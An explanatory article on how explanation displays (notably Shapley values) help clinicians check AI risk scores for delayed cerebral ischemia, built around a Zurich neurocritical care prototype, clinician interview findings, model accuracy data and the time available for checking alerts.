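# Explanation displays for AI risk scores in acute care: helping clinicians check a prediction quickly

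## What a clinician checks when an AI risk score appears

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a patient is to have a given event within a set period, usually expressed as a number from 0 to 1 or a percentage. In intensive care and emergency medicine, machine-learning models produce these scores by finding patterns in the records of past patients and applying them to new ones. Suppose a bedside screen shows a score of 0.8 for a patient recovering from a brain hemorrhage, meaning the model estimates an 80% chance that part of the brain will lose its blood supply within two days. The clinician can dismiss the score, look further before deciding, or act on it, for example by ordering an urgent scan.

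Any of these choices may be wrong. A needless scan exposes a critically ill patient to radiation and requires a trip out of the unit. Dismissing a warning may lead to permanent brain damage, and looking further takes minutes away from other patients. Some systems include an explanation display, the part of the screen that shows what drove the score and the information needed to interpret it. The clinician uses it to check whether the score makes sense for this patient before acting.

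Acute care covers the services whose benefit depends most on speed, such as emergency medicine, trauma surgery and intensive care. Neurocritical care is the branch of intensive care for life-threatening conditions of the brain and spinal cord. The Neurocritical Care Society, in *The Global Society for Multidisciplinary Neurocritical Care Teams*, lists stroke, traumatic brain injury and coma among the conditions its members treat. Moss, Corsar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying the Black Box*, call the setting cognitively challenging because staff must analyze large volumes of patient data and decide quickly, often on uncertain information. The data also contain gaps and measurement artifacts. A risk score is attractive because it condenses all this into a single number, but the volume of data also makes that number hard to verify.

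### Delayed cerebral ischemia and the value of a warning

An aneurysm is a weak, bulging stretch of artery wall. When one bursts at the surface of the brain, blood spills into the surrounding space. This is called an aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage, and it accounts for 5 to 10% of all strokes, according to *Delayed cerebral ischemia after aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage* (Marques, de Albuquerque and colleagues, 2025). *Acute care of aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage* (Kollmar, Huttner and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement by German-speaking specialists, puts the risk of a second bleed at 4 to 20% in the first 24 hours and recommends closing the aneurysm within that time if possible. Intensive care often continues for days or weeks afterwards.

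One reason for the long stay is delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI), a loss of blood supply to brain tissue in the days after the rupture. It affects about 30% of patients, usually between day 3 and day 14. *Diagnosis of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia in Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Abdulazim, Heilig and colleagues, 2023) gives the consensus definition. The patient must develop a new focal deficit, such as weakness on one side or loss of speech, or drop at least 2 points on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades eye opening, speech and movement. The change must last at least an hour, must not be apparent immediately after the aneurysm repair, and must have no other explanation. DCI is therefore a diagnosis of exclusion, so the team has to rule out infection, seizures, low blood pressure, a build-up of fluid in the brain and several other causes. Narrowed arteries on a scan do not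 confirm DCI, since about 70% of patients develop them and most of those never show clinical signs of it.

Prompt treatment can reverse delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI). Physicians raise the patient's blood pressure and, in some cases, treat the narrowed arteries through a catheter. Without adequate treatment, brain tissue may die. Marques and colleagues report death or permanent neurological deficits in 30 to 40% of patients with DCI.

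The standard way to detect delayed cerebral ischemia in an awake patient is to repeat a neurological examination every 2 to 4 hours. Even then, the onset can be vague, with a worsening headache or confusion that comes and goes. Sedation suppresses most of the responses this examination relies on. Staff cannot detect a new loss of speech in a patient who already cannot speak or follow instructions, and new weakness is hard to see in someone who barely moves. They can lower the sedation briefly to examine the patient, but *Perfusion Computed Tomography as a Screening Tool for Pending Delayed Cerebral Ischemia* notes that this is not always feasible in the most severely affected patients. In the DISCHARGE-1 study, described in *Similarities in the Electrographic Patterns of Delayed Cerebral Infarction and Brain Death*, clinicians could not assess 90 of 170 early survivors at any point in two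 weeks of observation.

*A Longitudinal Model for a Dynamic Risk Score* notes that for comatose patients, clinicians depend entirely on technical tests: ultrasound of the brain's arteries, recordings of its electrical activity, scans of blood flow, or probes in the tissue itself. Each has drawbacks, such as the need to move the patient or the small area that a probe covers. The consequences are visible in a series of 216 patients at a Turkish hospital, analyzed by Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*. A review panel found DCI in 60 of them. In 33 of the 60, the evidence was a new area of dead tissue on imaging, with no clinical deterioration that met the definition, so the diagnosis rested on the damage that treatment aims to prevent.

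A risk score could help by giving an earlier warning. Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event it predicts. In *Cerebral Vasospasm Detection and Delayed Cerebral Ischemia Prediction after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, de Andrade, Froio and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which a fall of more than 30% in the ratio of faster to slower brain waves preceded clinical onset by 6 to 24 hours. A prototype from a Zurich neurocritical care unit estimates the risk of delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI) over the following 48 hours, but the clinician may have less time than that because DCI may begin early in the window. The lead time must cover noticing the score, deciding whether to believe it (the checking time), any scan and the start of treatment.

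The scores are not accurate enough to follow without checking. Accuracy is often measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who later has the event received a higher score than one who does not. It ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect ranking. De Andrade and colleagues report AUCs of 0.68 to 0.88 for machine-learning models of DCI, against about 0.63 for traditional risk factors. Only 44% of the models had been independently validated, which is a reason for some caution about the higher figures.

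Experienced physicians do not do much better. Ay and colleagues gave the same records to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general-purpose language model, and to two intensive care specialists. All three scored between 0.70 and 0.76. At the cut-offs that best separated patients who developed DCI from those who did not, fewer than half of the patients the model flagged developed it, as did 13 to 18% of those it did not flag. About a quarter of the predictions the model rated as high-confidence were wrong. Clinicians who always act on a high score of this quality will order many unnecessary scans, and they will miss some cases if they rely on a low score to rule out DCI.

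### Three meanings of "does it make sense?"

Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, found that developers and clinicians meant different things by an explanation. Developers wanted users to understand what the model was doing. Clinicians wanted to know whether its results "make sense clinically". That everyday phrase can itself refer to at least three separate questions:

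- Are the inputs right? A laboratory value may be wrong, out of date or missing.
- Is the model's reasoning sound? The way the model turns inputs into a score may rest on a real regularity or on an accident of the data used to build it.
- Does the result fit this patient? The score may or may not agree with the patient's condition, treatment and history.

The answers can differ, as an example from pediatric intensive care shows. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) held focus groups with 21 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts death in hospital. Participants discussed a high score driven by a low Glasgow Coma Scale reading in a child who was sedated and paralyzed by medication at the time. The reading could be accurate, and linking low readings to death is medically reasonable because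 deep coma usually indicates severe illness. But the drugs could account for the low reading, and participants regarded such a score as clinically irrelevant. A clinician who checked only the laboratory values and the model's general logic would have accepted it.

Each kind of fault calls for a different response. A wrong input calls for a repeat measurement, after which the score may be usable. A misfit like the one above calls for discounting this score, perhaps for as long as the sedation lasts. Unsound reasoning affects every patient like this one, and a clinician at the bedside can do little about it beyond noticing a contributor (an input that raised or lowered the score) that looks strange. Developers and hospital committees need to test the model on patients from other hospitals before the score reaches a screen, because a check of a few minutes can't reasonably be expected to make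 up for missing validation.

Fit also depends on the baseline risk, which is the average in the comparison group. Barda and colleagues' participants said that a predicted risk of 40% would worry them more if they knew the baseline was 2%. Without the baseline, a clinician can't tell from the score how unusual the patient's risk is.

Even with better data, clinicians will have difficulty judging whether a score fits the patient. An early warning is most useful while the patient still looks stable, which is when the score and the bedside impression disagree. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its operators had to delay alerts until symptoms appeared, because clinicians trusted them only then, and the delay shortened the warning time. The difficulty is greater with DCI in a sedated patient, because the examination that might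 confirm or contradict the score is largely unavailable. Such a patient would look the same whether or not the score was right, so an unchanged appearance is weak evidence against a high score.

### What a Shapley value measures

Many explanation displays use Shapley values to show how much each input contributed to a patient's risk score. An input's Shapley value is its share of the difference between that score and the model's average score. The method comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among players who contributed unequally. In a risk model, the inputs are the players and the difference from the average score is the winnings.

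For a model with the set of inputs $N$, numbering $n$ in all, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

$S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, including the empty group, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. Software commonly approximates $v(S)$ by averaging the model's output over the values that the unknown inputs take in other patients. The difference in the large parentheses is the change in the output when $i$ joins the group. The fraction weights this change by the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A Shapley value is the average change that an input produces over every order in which the inputs could become known.

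For example, a model with two inputs, A and B, might output 0.10 when neither is known, 0.30 when only A is known, 0.20 when only B is known and 0.60 when both are known.

| Order in which the inputs become known | Change credited to A | Change credited to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.30 | 0.20 |

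A receives 0.30 and B receives 0.20, which together account for the whole rise of 0.50, from 0.10 to 0.60. Much of the method's appeal is that it leaves no part of the score unexplained.

The example also shows that the method can hide an interaction between A and B. Alone, A raises the output by 0.20 and B raises it by 0.10, for a total of 0.30. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the method splits it evenly between them. A clinician who sees "B: +0.20" cannot tell that half of that amount depends on A. Such interactions are common in medicine, where two mild abnormalities together matter more than either suggests alone.

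Moss and colleagues list other drawbacks. The calculation takes a lot of computing time, since the number of groups doubles with each added input and reaches 1,024 for a model with ten. The method also assigns a value to every input, but a hurried reader might prefer to see only the few that matter.

Above all, Shapley values describe the model, not the causes of illness. The values for A and B would be the same whether A damages the brain, results from the damage, or merely tends to occur in the same patients. The Zurich prototype's inputs include creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Bienefeld and colleagues warn that if users could enter a lower creatinine value and watch the DCI score fall, they might wrongly conclude that improving kidney function had reduced the actual risk of DCI. Their model had learned only correlations, so the lower score would not be evidence that treatment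 works.

Barda and colleagues make the same distinction using two terms from earlier work. Explainability concerns which parts of a model and its inputs contributed to a prediction, while causability concerns how well an explanation gives a human expert causal understanding. They designed their displays only for explainability, but readers are still likely to infer causes. Moss and colleagues point out that such methods show which data contributed most to an output but not why, so clinicians are left to fill in the reasoning themselves, and their prior knowledge and experience may bias it.

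Shapley values can still help a clinician check a score. They show which inputs would matter most if they were wrong, and they can expose a contributor with no plausible link to the outcome. They are only a starting point for judging whether the score fits the patient. In the pediatric example, a large Shapley value beside the coma reading would direct the clinician to the right input, but the deciding fact is that the child was sedated, and the clinician has to learn that from the chart or at the bedside.

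### Why speed and quality belong together

Overreliance means following AI output when it is wrong. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to an automated suggestion or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. Low scores can lead to missed problems, which are easy to overlook in a discussion of high scores. For example, a score of 0.1 for a sedated patient may reassure a team enough to postpone a scan they would otherwise have ordered, and nothing on the screen will prompt anyone to check.

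Clinicians can also reject a correct score. Bienefeld and colleagues point to the risk of confirmation bias, which means favoring evidence that agrees with what one already believes. A clinician with this bias will accept scores that match their first impression and dispute the rest, which removes much of the reason for having a score. How well a clinician checks scores therefore depends on both how many wrong scores they catch and how many correct ones they keep.

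Review time alone doesn't measure how many wrong scores clinicians catch or how many correct ones they reject. In an invented case, 20 of 100 scores are wrong. With one display, clinicians spend 10 seconds on each score, accept nearly all of them and catch 2 of the 20 errors. With another, they spend 40 seconds on each, catch 12 errors and reject 5 of the 80 correct scores, losing those warnings. The slower display catches 10 more errors but takes 50 more minutes in total. Whether it is better depends on how the harm of a missed stroke compares with that of a needless scan, and on what else the staff would have done with the 50 minutes.

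To compare two displays fairly, researchers need to measure both time and accuracy with the same clinicians on the same cases, and some of the scores in those cases have to be wrong. If they measured only time, the faster display would rank higher even though its users hardly checked anything. A display that takes ten minutes to read could rank higher on accuracy alone, but nobody on a busy unit would open it, and a slow check uses up lead time.

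## A Zurich neurocritical care unit's risk display and what its clinicians wanted

The neurocritical care unit at University Hospital Zurich has 12 beds and treats about 1,200 patients a year, most of them for severe stroke, brain tumors or epilepsy. Between October 2020 and December 2021, clinicians and developers there designed a tool to predict delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI). Bienefeld and colleagues surveyed the staff at the start of the project and later watched some of them read a prototype screen. The study is especially useful because it links clinicians' reactions to specific panels of the display.

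The team planned to run the tool inside the ICU Cockpit, the unit's platform for collecting and displaying patient data. Sensors in a modern intensive care unit collect up to 100 GB of data per patient per day, according to *ICU Cockpit*, a project page from FHNW, the Swiss university whose designers built the interface. The DCI model uses very little of this data. Its inputs are facts recorded at admission and the results of routine blood tests.

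### How the model arrives at a score

The risk score is the average of two models' outputs. The static model uses information that stays the same after admission: age, high blood pressure, diabetes, cardiovascular disease, a build-up of fluid in the brain, and five scales of hemorrhage severity. The dynamic model uses blood results that the unit updates throughout the stay, including the white-cell count, two markers of inflammation, creatinine, and serum osmolality (how concentrated the blood is). The developers started with 60 candidate inputs and used software to select the most useful ones for each model.

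Both models consist of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients through a series of splits, such as whether a blood value is above a cut-off, and the model combines the trees' results. Nobody can follow hundreds of splits by eye, so the developers used Shapley values to summarize what drove a score.

The team built the models from the records of 143 patients, of whom 48% had DCI. They lined up the DCI patients' records by the time of the event so that the dynamic model could learn what blood results look like in the 48 hours beforehand. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on some patients and tests it on the rest, the combined score had an AUC of 0.747, so it ranked a patient with DCI above one without about three times in four. The dynamic model alone reached 0.729 and the static model 0.679. The combined score's reported uncertainty of ±0.094 is much larger than its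 lead over the dynamic model, so the data do not establish that averaging helped.

Averaging the static and dynamic scores affects what an alarm means. The example patient on the prototype screen has a static score of 0.91 and a dynamic score of 0.72, which average to 0.815, displayed as 0.8. The developers give 0.7 as a possible alarm threshold. This patient would cross it once the dynamic score passed 0.49, so fairly ordinary blood results could set off the alarm. A patient with a static score of 0.40 would need a dynamic score of 1.00 to reach the threshold. A clinician who saw only the combined number could not tell whether something had changed that day or whether the alarm mostly reflected what the team knew at admission.

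### What clinicians expected before they saw the screen

The study began with a survey, which 95 clinicians completed (a response rate of 89%). About 60% were nurses, and the average respondent had 16 years of experience. They watched a video about the planned tool and read about a patient with ambiguous signs of approaching DCI. They described how they would assess that patient with and without the tool, and rated their expectations on a scale from 1 to 7.

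Clinicians' average rating was 6.37 for intention to use the tool, 5.29 for how useful they expected it to be, and 4.15 for how easy they expected it to be to use. Bienefeld and colleagues found that gender, profession and years of experience together explained only 1.7% of the variation in intention to use it, which was no better than chance. Expected usefulness and ease of use explained a further 15.8%.

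Staff who expected the tool to help them with little effort were therefore somewhat more willing to use it, whatever their profession or seniority. But this expectation left more than 80% of the variation in willingness unexplained. Most respondents also gave ratings near the top of the scale, so there was little variation to explain. Nobody had used the tool yet, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that people will use it. Some respondents may also have been polite, since Emanuela Keller, the study's last author, is head physician in the unit, according to USZ Foundation's *Recovering in peace*.

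### The demand for an answer "within minutes"

In a 90-minute online focus group with three clinicians and three developers, an attending physician (a senior doctor responsible for patients) said that after a high score, they needed to see "within minutes" whether the results made sense and whether to order an emergency CT scan or give a transfusion. "We don't have much time to waste by checking for more details," the physician said, adding that these patients can get worse very quickly.

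This is one clinician's stated need. Bienefeld and colleagues report no measured checking time for either the unit's existing practice or the prototype. "Within minutes" could mean two minutes or fifteen, which would justify quite different screens. The later interviews can't supply this measurement because they took place online, lasted 46 minutes on average, and involved no patient who needed a decision.

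The focus group nevertheless shaped the design. The team concluded that the high stakes and the need for rapid decisions left little room for extensive interaction or advanced analysis tools. So they showed a quick overview first and let users open the slower features only if they wanted them, an approach known as details on demand.

### The screen, panel by panel

The prototype shows factors that raise the risk of DCI in pink and factors that lower it in blue. All its timelines move together, so pointing at a moment on one chart shows the exact values for that moment on the others.

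| Panel | What it shows | How clinicians responded in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| A. Header | The selected patient | No reaction reported |
| B. Overview | The combined score of 0.8, its two parts, and a bar that turns pink above the alarm threshold | An attending physician read it easily, then wanted to know whether it made clinical sense |
| C. Static contributors | A bar for each admission factor, in order of importance, with its Shapley value | Accepted, because the factors were familiar |
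| D. DCI probability | The combined score over time, with high-risk periods colored in and a dashed line for the static score | Used to find a high-risk day, but the physician wanted to know what staff had done that day |
| E. Dynamic contributors | A heatmap with one row per blood test, colored by its Shapley value at each moment | An attending physician rejected it as unnecessary; others questioned particular blood tests |
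| F. Added timelines | Raw values that the user opens, such as heart rate or pressure inside the skull | No direct reaction reported; clinicians looked up context in the separate health record |

Panels C and E both display Shapley values, but clinicians accepted panel C and disputed panel E. This may be partly because panel C has one bar per factor, while readers of panel E must follow about ten rows of changing color. The content may also matter, because panel C's static factors are severity grades and diagnoses that neurocritical care physicians use all the time, while several of the blood tests in panel E have no well-known connection with DCI. The study did not vary the chart and the content separately, so it cannot show which of them led clinicians to dispute panel E.

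### Where developers and clinicians disagreed

The researchers held 11 interviews. Four, held without the prototype, explored what developers and clinicians understood by an explanation. In the other seven, clinicians looked at the prototype and said aloud how they interpreted it. Two social scientists coded the transcripts, checking them against the video to see which part of the screen each remark referred to. The comparison has limited evidence from developers, because the project had only four (one data scientist, one product designer and two software engineers) and all of them had worked on this tool.

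The first disagreement was about the purpose of an explanation. The developers had added Shapley values to make the model interpretable, but the attending physician who dismissed the heatmap said of them, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician." The same physician noticed that the score had been high on November 30 and wanted to know what had happened then, including whether the team had done a CT scan and whether the patient had developed DCI. The physician also asked whether giving mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull, would reduce the risk.

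Bienefeld and colleagues say clinicians were looking for clinical plausibility, meaning that a score and its contributors agree with the patient's condition and with established medical knowledge. The questions about November 30 also test the model against the patient's own history. If the score had been high that day and a scan had shown normal blood flow, the physician would have had a reason to discount today's high score. A Shapley value can't provide that kind of evidence. The mannitol question is harder to answer because it requires knowing what effect a treatment would have.

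Developers and clinicians also disagreed about which evidence to trust. The developers relied on the data because the model had selected the factors that predicted best. Clinicians regarded the prediction as "only one piece of the puzzle" and gave more weight to examining the patient. One attending physician pointed out that the tool cannot see, hear or touch anyone, so it cannot detect that a patient can no longer move an arm. This is correct, because the dynamic model uses only blood results. The Glasgow Coma Scale was among the candidate inputs, but the selection step dropped it. A resident, a doctor still in specialist training, suggested a place on the screen to enter examination findings and see how they combined with the other data. For those findings to affect the score, the developers would have to train a new model that included them, and even then the findings would help least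 with sedated patients.

Finally, the developers hoped that machine learning would discover unknown patterns, while clinicians said they would trust the tool only if it relied on established knowledge from clinical studies. Bienefeld and colleagues call these attitudes exploration and exploitation, terms from research on how organizations learn. A model that uses only well-known relationships may add little to what an experienced physician already suspects, but a physician with only minutes to decide cannot investigate a new relationship.

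### White cells and creatinine

This disagreement came up over two blood tests. A resident physician saw that a high white-cell count had turned part of the display pink, but knew of no relationship between white cells and DCI and wondered whether it was "just a random correlation."

Researchers had reported such a relationship years earlier. *A Longitudinal Model for a Dynamic Risk Score*, a later paper on the Zurich model, cites a 2010 study that linked higher white-cell and platelet counts to DCI. *Time Course of Peripheral Leukocytosis and Clinical Outcomes After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* found higher white-cell counts in patients with DCI on every day except the day of the hemorrhage. The resident didn't know about this evidence, and a short note about it on the screen might have settled the doubt.

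Such a note would not have completed the check, though. Piffko, Ricklefs and colleagues (2023) point out in *Corticosteroid-Dependent Leukocytosis Masks the Predictive Potential of White Blood Cells* that corticosteroids also raise the white-cell count, which can hide its value for predicting DCI. It would have been more useful at the bedside to ask whether the patient was taking steroids. The model's inputs do not include medication, so the clinician would have to look that up elsewhere.

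The creatinine example is less clear-cut. An attending physician noticed that creatinine kept appearing as a contributor and said no published evidence connected it with DCI, which made the tool hard to trust. But the physician added that if the machine were right, creatinine would be a new marker of the condition and "the potential for learning would be huge." Lampmann, Hadjiathanasiou and colleagues (2022), in *Early Serum Creatinine Levels after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Predict Functional Neurological Outcome*, studied 369 patients and found that those with creatinine of at least 1.0 mg/dL were less likely to have a good outcome at six months. That study measured overall recovery, which depends on much besides DCI. Kidney trouble also predicts poor outcomes in intensive care patients generally, so creatinine may partly be a sign of how ill someone is.

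Clinicians can also trust a familiar contributor too readily. The resident who questioned the white-cell count accepted the patient's Hunt and Hess grade, a measure of clinical condition after the hemorrhage, because its relationship with DCI was "well established." In the unit's later set of 218 patients, however, the Hunt and Hess grade had no significant association with DCI. The two most severe grades were about equally common in patients who developed DCI (28%) and those who did not (26%). The resident also accepted the Barrow Neurological Institute grade, which describes the bleeding on a CT scan, and the data supported this. Of the patients with DCI, 58% had one of the top two grades, compared with 36% of the others. One hospital's records don't overturn the wider literature on Hunt and Hess, but they do suggest that clinicians can find a contributor convincing even when it carries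 little information about their own patients.

The reverse could happen with diabetes. Among the 218 patients, 3% of those with DCI had diabetes, compared with 11% of the rest. The difference may be due to chance, but the later static model kept diabetes as an input. If the model learned that pattern, the display would show diabetes lowering a patient's risk. Many clinicians would probably find that implausible, and they couldn't quickly tell whether it came from a real relationship or from a small sample.

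### Advice that asks for more interaction

In a conference talk, *Solving the XAI conundrum* (2023), Bienefeld listed five ways to narrow the gap between developers and clinicians: causal inference, counterfactual ("what if") queries, interactive visualizations, personalized explanations and contextual information. The published study also recommends more interactivity, such as letting clinicians compare a patient with others of the same age or adjust an input to see how the score changes.

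This is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion from the focus group that clinicians had no time for extensive interaction. Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge that staff in the unit had very little time for such features and that changing an input in this model could mislead them about causes. They propose that systems support both attitudes, with exploration for purposes such as research and quick checks against established standards when time is short. They also recommend teaching clinicians to switch between the two. That division is reasonable, but it means that much of the interactive part would serve people reviewing past cases, and an attending physician with a deteriorating patient would still need a screen that works without it.

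Some of the clinicians' requests would not require more interaction. They were already opening the electronic health record next to the prototype to find the patient's history, test results and scans, because the record system's closed design had prevented the team from integrating the two. If the probability chart had marked each CT scan and each dose of mannitol, the physician who asked about November 30 would have seen much of the answer at a glance. The screen would hold more information, but the check would probably take less time. Entering examination findings by hand would make the check longer, unless the tool could take them from notes that nurses already write.

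The study cannot show which additions are worth the time they take, because the researchers tested one prototype in one hospital and did not compare it with another design. They attribute the narrow sample partly to the COVID-19 pandemic, which prevented them from reaching clinicians in other intensive care units. They also did not ask participants to judge scores known to be wrong, so the interviews show what clinicians found convincing but not whether they were right to be convinced.

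### What the group has published since

A later study, *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2024), offers some support for the finding about plausibility. It drew on interviews with 61 intensive care physicians and nurses and a survey of 19 data scientists. Clinicians said they did not need to understand an algorithm if its results were interpretable, much as people can drive a car without knowing how the engine works. They also wanted recommendations to be plausible for the particular patient. However, they were giving opinions about AI in general, without a risk score in front of them. One nurse complained that current systems need so much supervision that they become "more like a double effort" and leave less time for patients, and a slow check could have the same effect.

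In *A Longitudinal Model for a Dynamic Risk Score* (2024), the group also enlarged the DCI model, using data from 218 patients, and kept much the same screen. The combined model had an AUC of 0.73 in the same test as before, with records lined up by the time of DCI. Clinicians at the bedside don't know when or whether DCI will occur, so the team also ran a more realistic simulation in which the model trained on all the other patients and then scored each patient every hour of their stay. The AUC fell to 0.63 when the model had to distinguish the 48 hours before DCI from other times.

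Accuracy also depended on how many days had passed since the hemorrhage:

| Days since first symptoms | Static AUC | Dynamic AUC | Combined AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4.2 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 4.2 to 5.4 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 5.4 to 6.9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 6.9 to 8.8 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 8.8 to 14 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

In the first interval, the combined score ranked patients barely better than chance because it averaged in the static model's score, which did slightly worse than chance. The researchers recommend relying on the dynamic score until day 5.4 and on the combined score afterwards. But the display gives the combined score the most prominent place throughout, so a clinician following the recommendation on day 3 would have to look past it and remember to use the dynamic score.

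The same simulation shows why a score of 0.8 should not be read as an 80% chance of DCI. Between days 5.4 and 6.9, the team needed a threshold of 0.37 to catch 80% of the hours that preceded DCI. Only 16% of the hours above that threshold were followed by DCI within 48 hours. If the scores were true probabilities, the figure would have been at least 37%. The published numbers also imply that about 13% of all hours in that interval preceded DCI, so crossing the threshold raised the risk only from 13% to 16%. A much higher score should indicate a higher risk, but the researchers do not report how much higher. The scores probably overstate the risk partly because 41% of the patients in the training data had DCI, while at any given hour on the ward far fewer are within two days of it.

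The newest version adds heart rate variability, the small changes in the time between heartbeats. Schütz, Boss and colleagues (2026), in *Heart Rate Variability Integrated into a Longitudinal Multimodal Model*, could use only 101 of 339 patients, mainly because the others' heart recordings had gaps or artifacts. Their combined model reached an AUC of 0.68 with records lined up by the event and 0.62 in the hourly simulation. A direct comparison with the earlier model is unreliable because this group was smaller and somewhat sicker. Heart rate variability was informative, since removing it lowered the AUC by 0.11, twice the loss from removing the blood results.

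But it would make the explanation harder to check. The new model has 325 inputs, and 173 of them describe heart rate variability. A physician can compare a white-cell count with a familiar normal range, but few could say what to expect from the 48-hour median of normalized low-frequency power, the best predictor among the heart measures. Schütz and colleagues add that sedatives, infections and drugs that support blood pressure all affect these measures, so a clinician would have to consider each of them before accepting heart rate variability as a sign of DCI.

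Schütz and colleagues also mention that the earlier DCI model was already running live in the ICU Cockpit. Staff may not have been acting on its scores, however. According to University Hospital Zurich's *Research Group Prof. Dr. Emanuela Keller*, new tools go through silent validation, where they run on live data without influencing care, before they enter clinical testing.

A clinical trial of the ICU Cockpit software began in March 2021. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ICU Cockpit Apps* lists it as suspended, with a planned enrollment of 1,000 patients. A more recent copy of the registry entry on Syfrah (2021), updated in May 2026, lists an enrollment of 90 and shows that the trial was terminated in April 2026, without giving a reason. The investigators had planned to compare the tool's DCI scores with medical experts' probability estimates and to survey 65 staff members about the software's usability.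 Neither of the group's later papers on the model reports results from these comparisons or tests the screen with clinicians. The best evidence on how people read the screen is still the seven think-aloud interviews from the original study.

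## How much time acute care leaves for a check

The Zurich physician who needed an answer "within minutes" had two reasons to hurry. The patient might get worse before treatment could start, and other patients on the unit also needed attention. Each reason separately limits how long a check can take, and a check can meet one limit but exceed the other.

The clinical limit is the longest that a check can last and still leave time to act on the score. If $L$ is the lead time, $d$ is the delay before anyone notices the score, and $a$ is the time needed to act, then

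$$\text{clinical limit} = L - d - a$$

The attention limit depends on how much work the staff have. If they must check $n$ scores and each check takes $t$ minutes, then

$$\text{total checking time} = n \times t$$

If staff can spare $A$ minutes a day to check $n$ scores, the average check can take at most $A/n$ minutes. Doubling the number of scores halves the time available for each.

### Why a 48-hour prediction can leave only minutes

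A high score from the Zurich model may come well under 48 hours before delayed cerebral ischemia (DCI) begins. If onsets were spread evenly across the 48-hour window, one in eight would come within the first six hours. The clinician can't tell which patients those are, so it is safer to assume a short lead time. A score that relies on blood tests also can't rise until the laboratory returns a new result, and by then DCI may already have begun.

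Acting on the score also takes time. Staff have to find a scanner slot, prepare the patient and the monitoring equipment for the trip, and send someone along. In an invented case, DCI begins 240 minutes after the score crosses the alarm threshold. The team is busy with a new admission and notices the score after 90 minutes. Arranging the scan, moving the patient, reading the images and starting treatment take another 135 minutes. The clinical limit is 240 − 90 − 135 = 15 minutes. Had the team noticed the score 20 minutes later, the limit would be −5 minutes, and treatment would start after DCI began even if the team decided instantly.

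A better explanation display can shorten the check, but it does little about the other delays. In this case, cutting the check from 3 minutes to 30 seconds would save 2.5 minutes, while getting the message to the team immediately would save 90 minutes. The display helps more with the limit on clinicians' attention, because it saves time on every score.

### The workload on a 12-bed unit

Consider a hypothetical unit with 12 beds, where models flag two scores per bed per day. Staff have 24 scores to check.

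| Time per check | Calculation | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 24 × 3 | 72 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 24 × 0.5 | 12 minutes |

Three minutes is a realistic time for reading a patient's record. In *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (McInerney, Flynn and colleagues, 2024), four clinicians were asked to quickly review the records of intensive care patients they had never seen. They took almost 3 minutes on average to read a record, before seeing any prediction. The study covered only 24 cases, and a clinician who already knows the patient would probably need less time.

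Computer logs from 35,187 visits to three emergency departments show that attending physicians spent a median of 1.05 minutes reviewing each patient's record, and 17 seconds or less in a quarter of visits (Iscoe, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024, *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter*). Residents and other staff did some of the record work, so these figures don't cover the whole team. Iscoe and colleagues suggest that about a minute may be too little for an adequate review, which is a reason not to treat current practice as a target for checking time.

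A daily total of 72 minutes would be a lot for many units. *Structure and concept of ICU rounds*, a survey of intensive care units, reports a median of 60 minutes for the main daily round and an average of 4.3 minutes per patient. Checking two scores for a patient at 3 minutes each would take longer than that average. But respondents to *A Survey of Rounding Practices in Canadian Adult Intensive Care Units* reported a median of 15 minutes per patient. Both surveys rely on staff members' own estimates.

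Two flagged scores per bed per day is more than one model would usually produce. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) describes two Australian hospitals that use a vital-signs score to detect deterioration. The larger hospital, with just over 1,000 beds, had about 150,000 alerts a year, or roughly 0.4 per bed per day. The smaller one, with 175 beds, had about 42,000, or roughly 0.7 per bed per day. The rate could be higher in intensive care, where patients are sicker and a unit may run several models at once. Clinicians there would also have to divide their attention between risk scores and other alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites a study in which critical care patients generated about 100 alerts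 of all kinds per day in the electronic record.

### How false alarms use up the time

In the Zurich model's hourly simulation, 16% of flagged scores were correct. At that rate, about 4 of the hypothetical unit's 24 flagged scores would be correct. At 3 minutes per check, staff would spend 60 of their 72 minutes checking the 20 false alarms.

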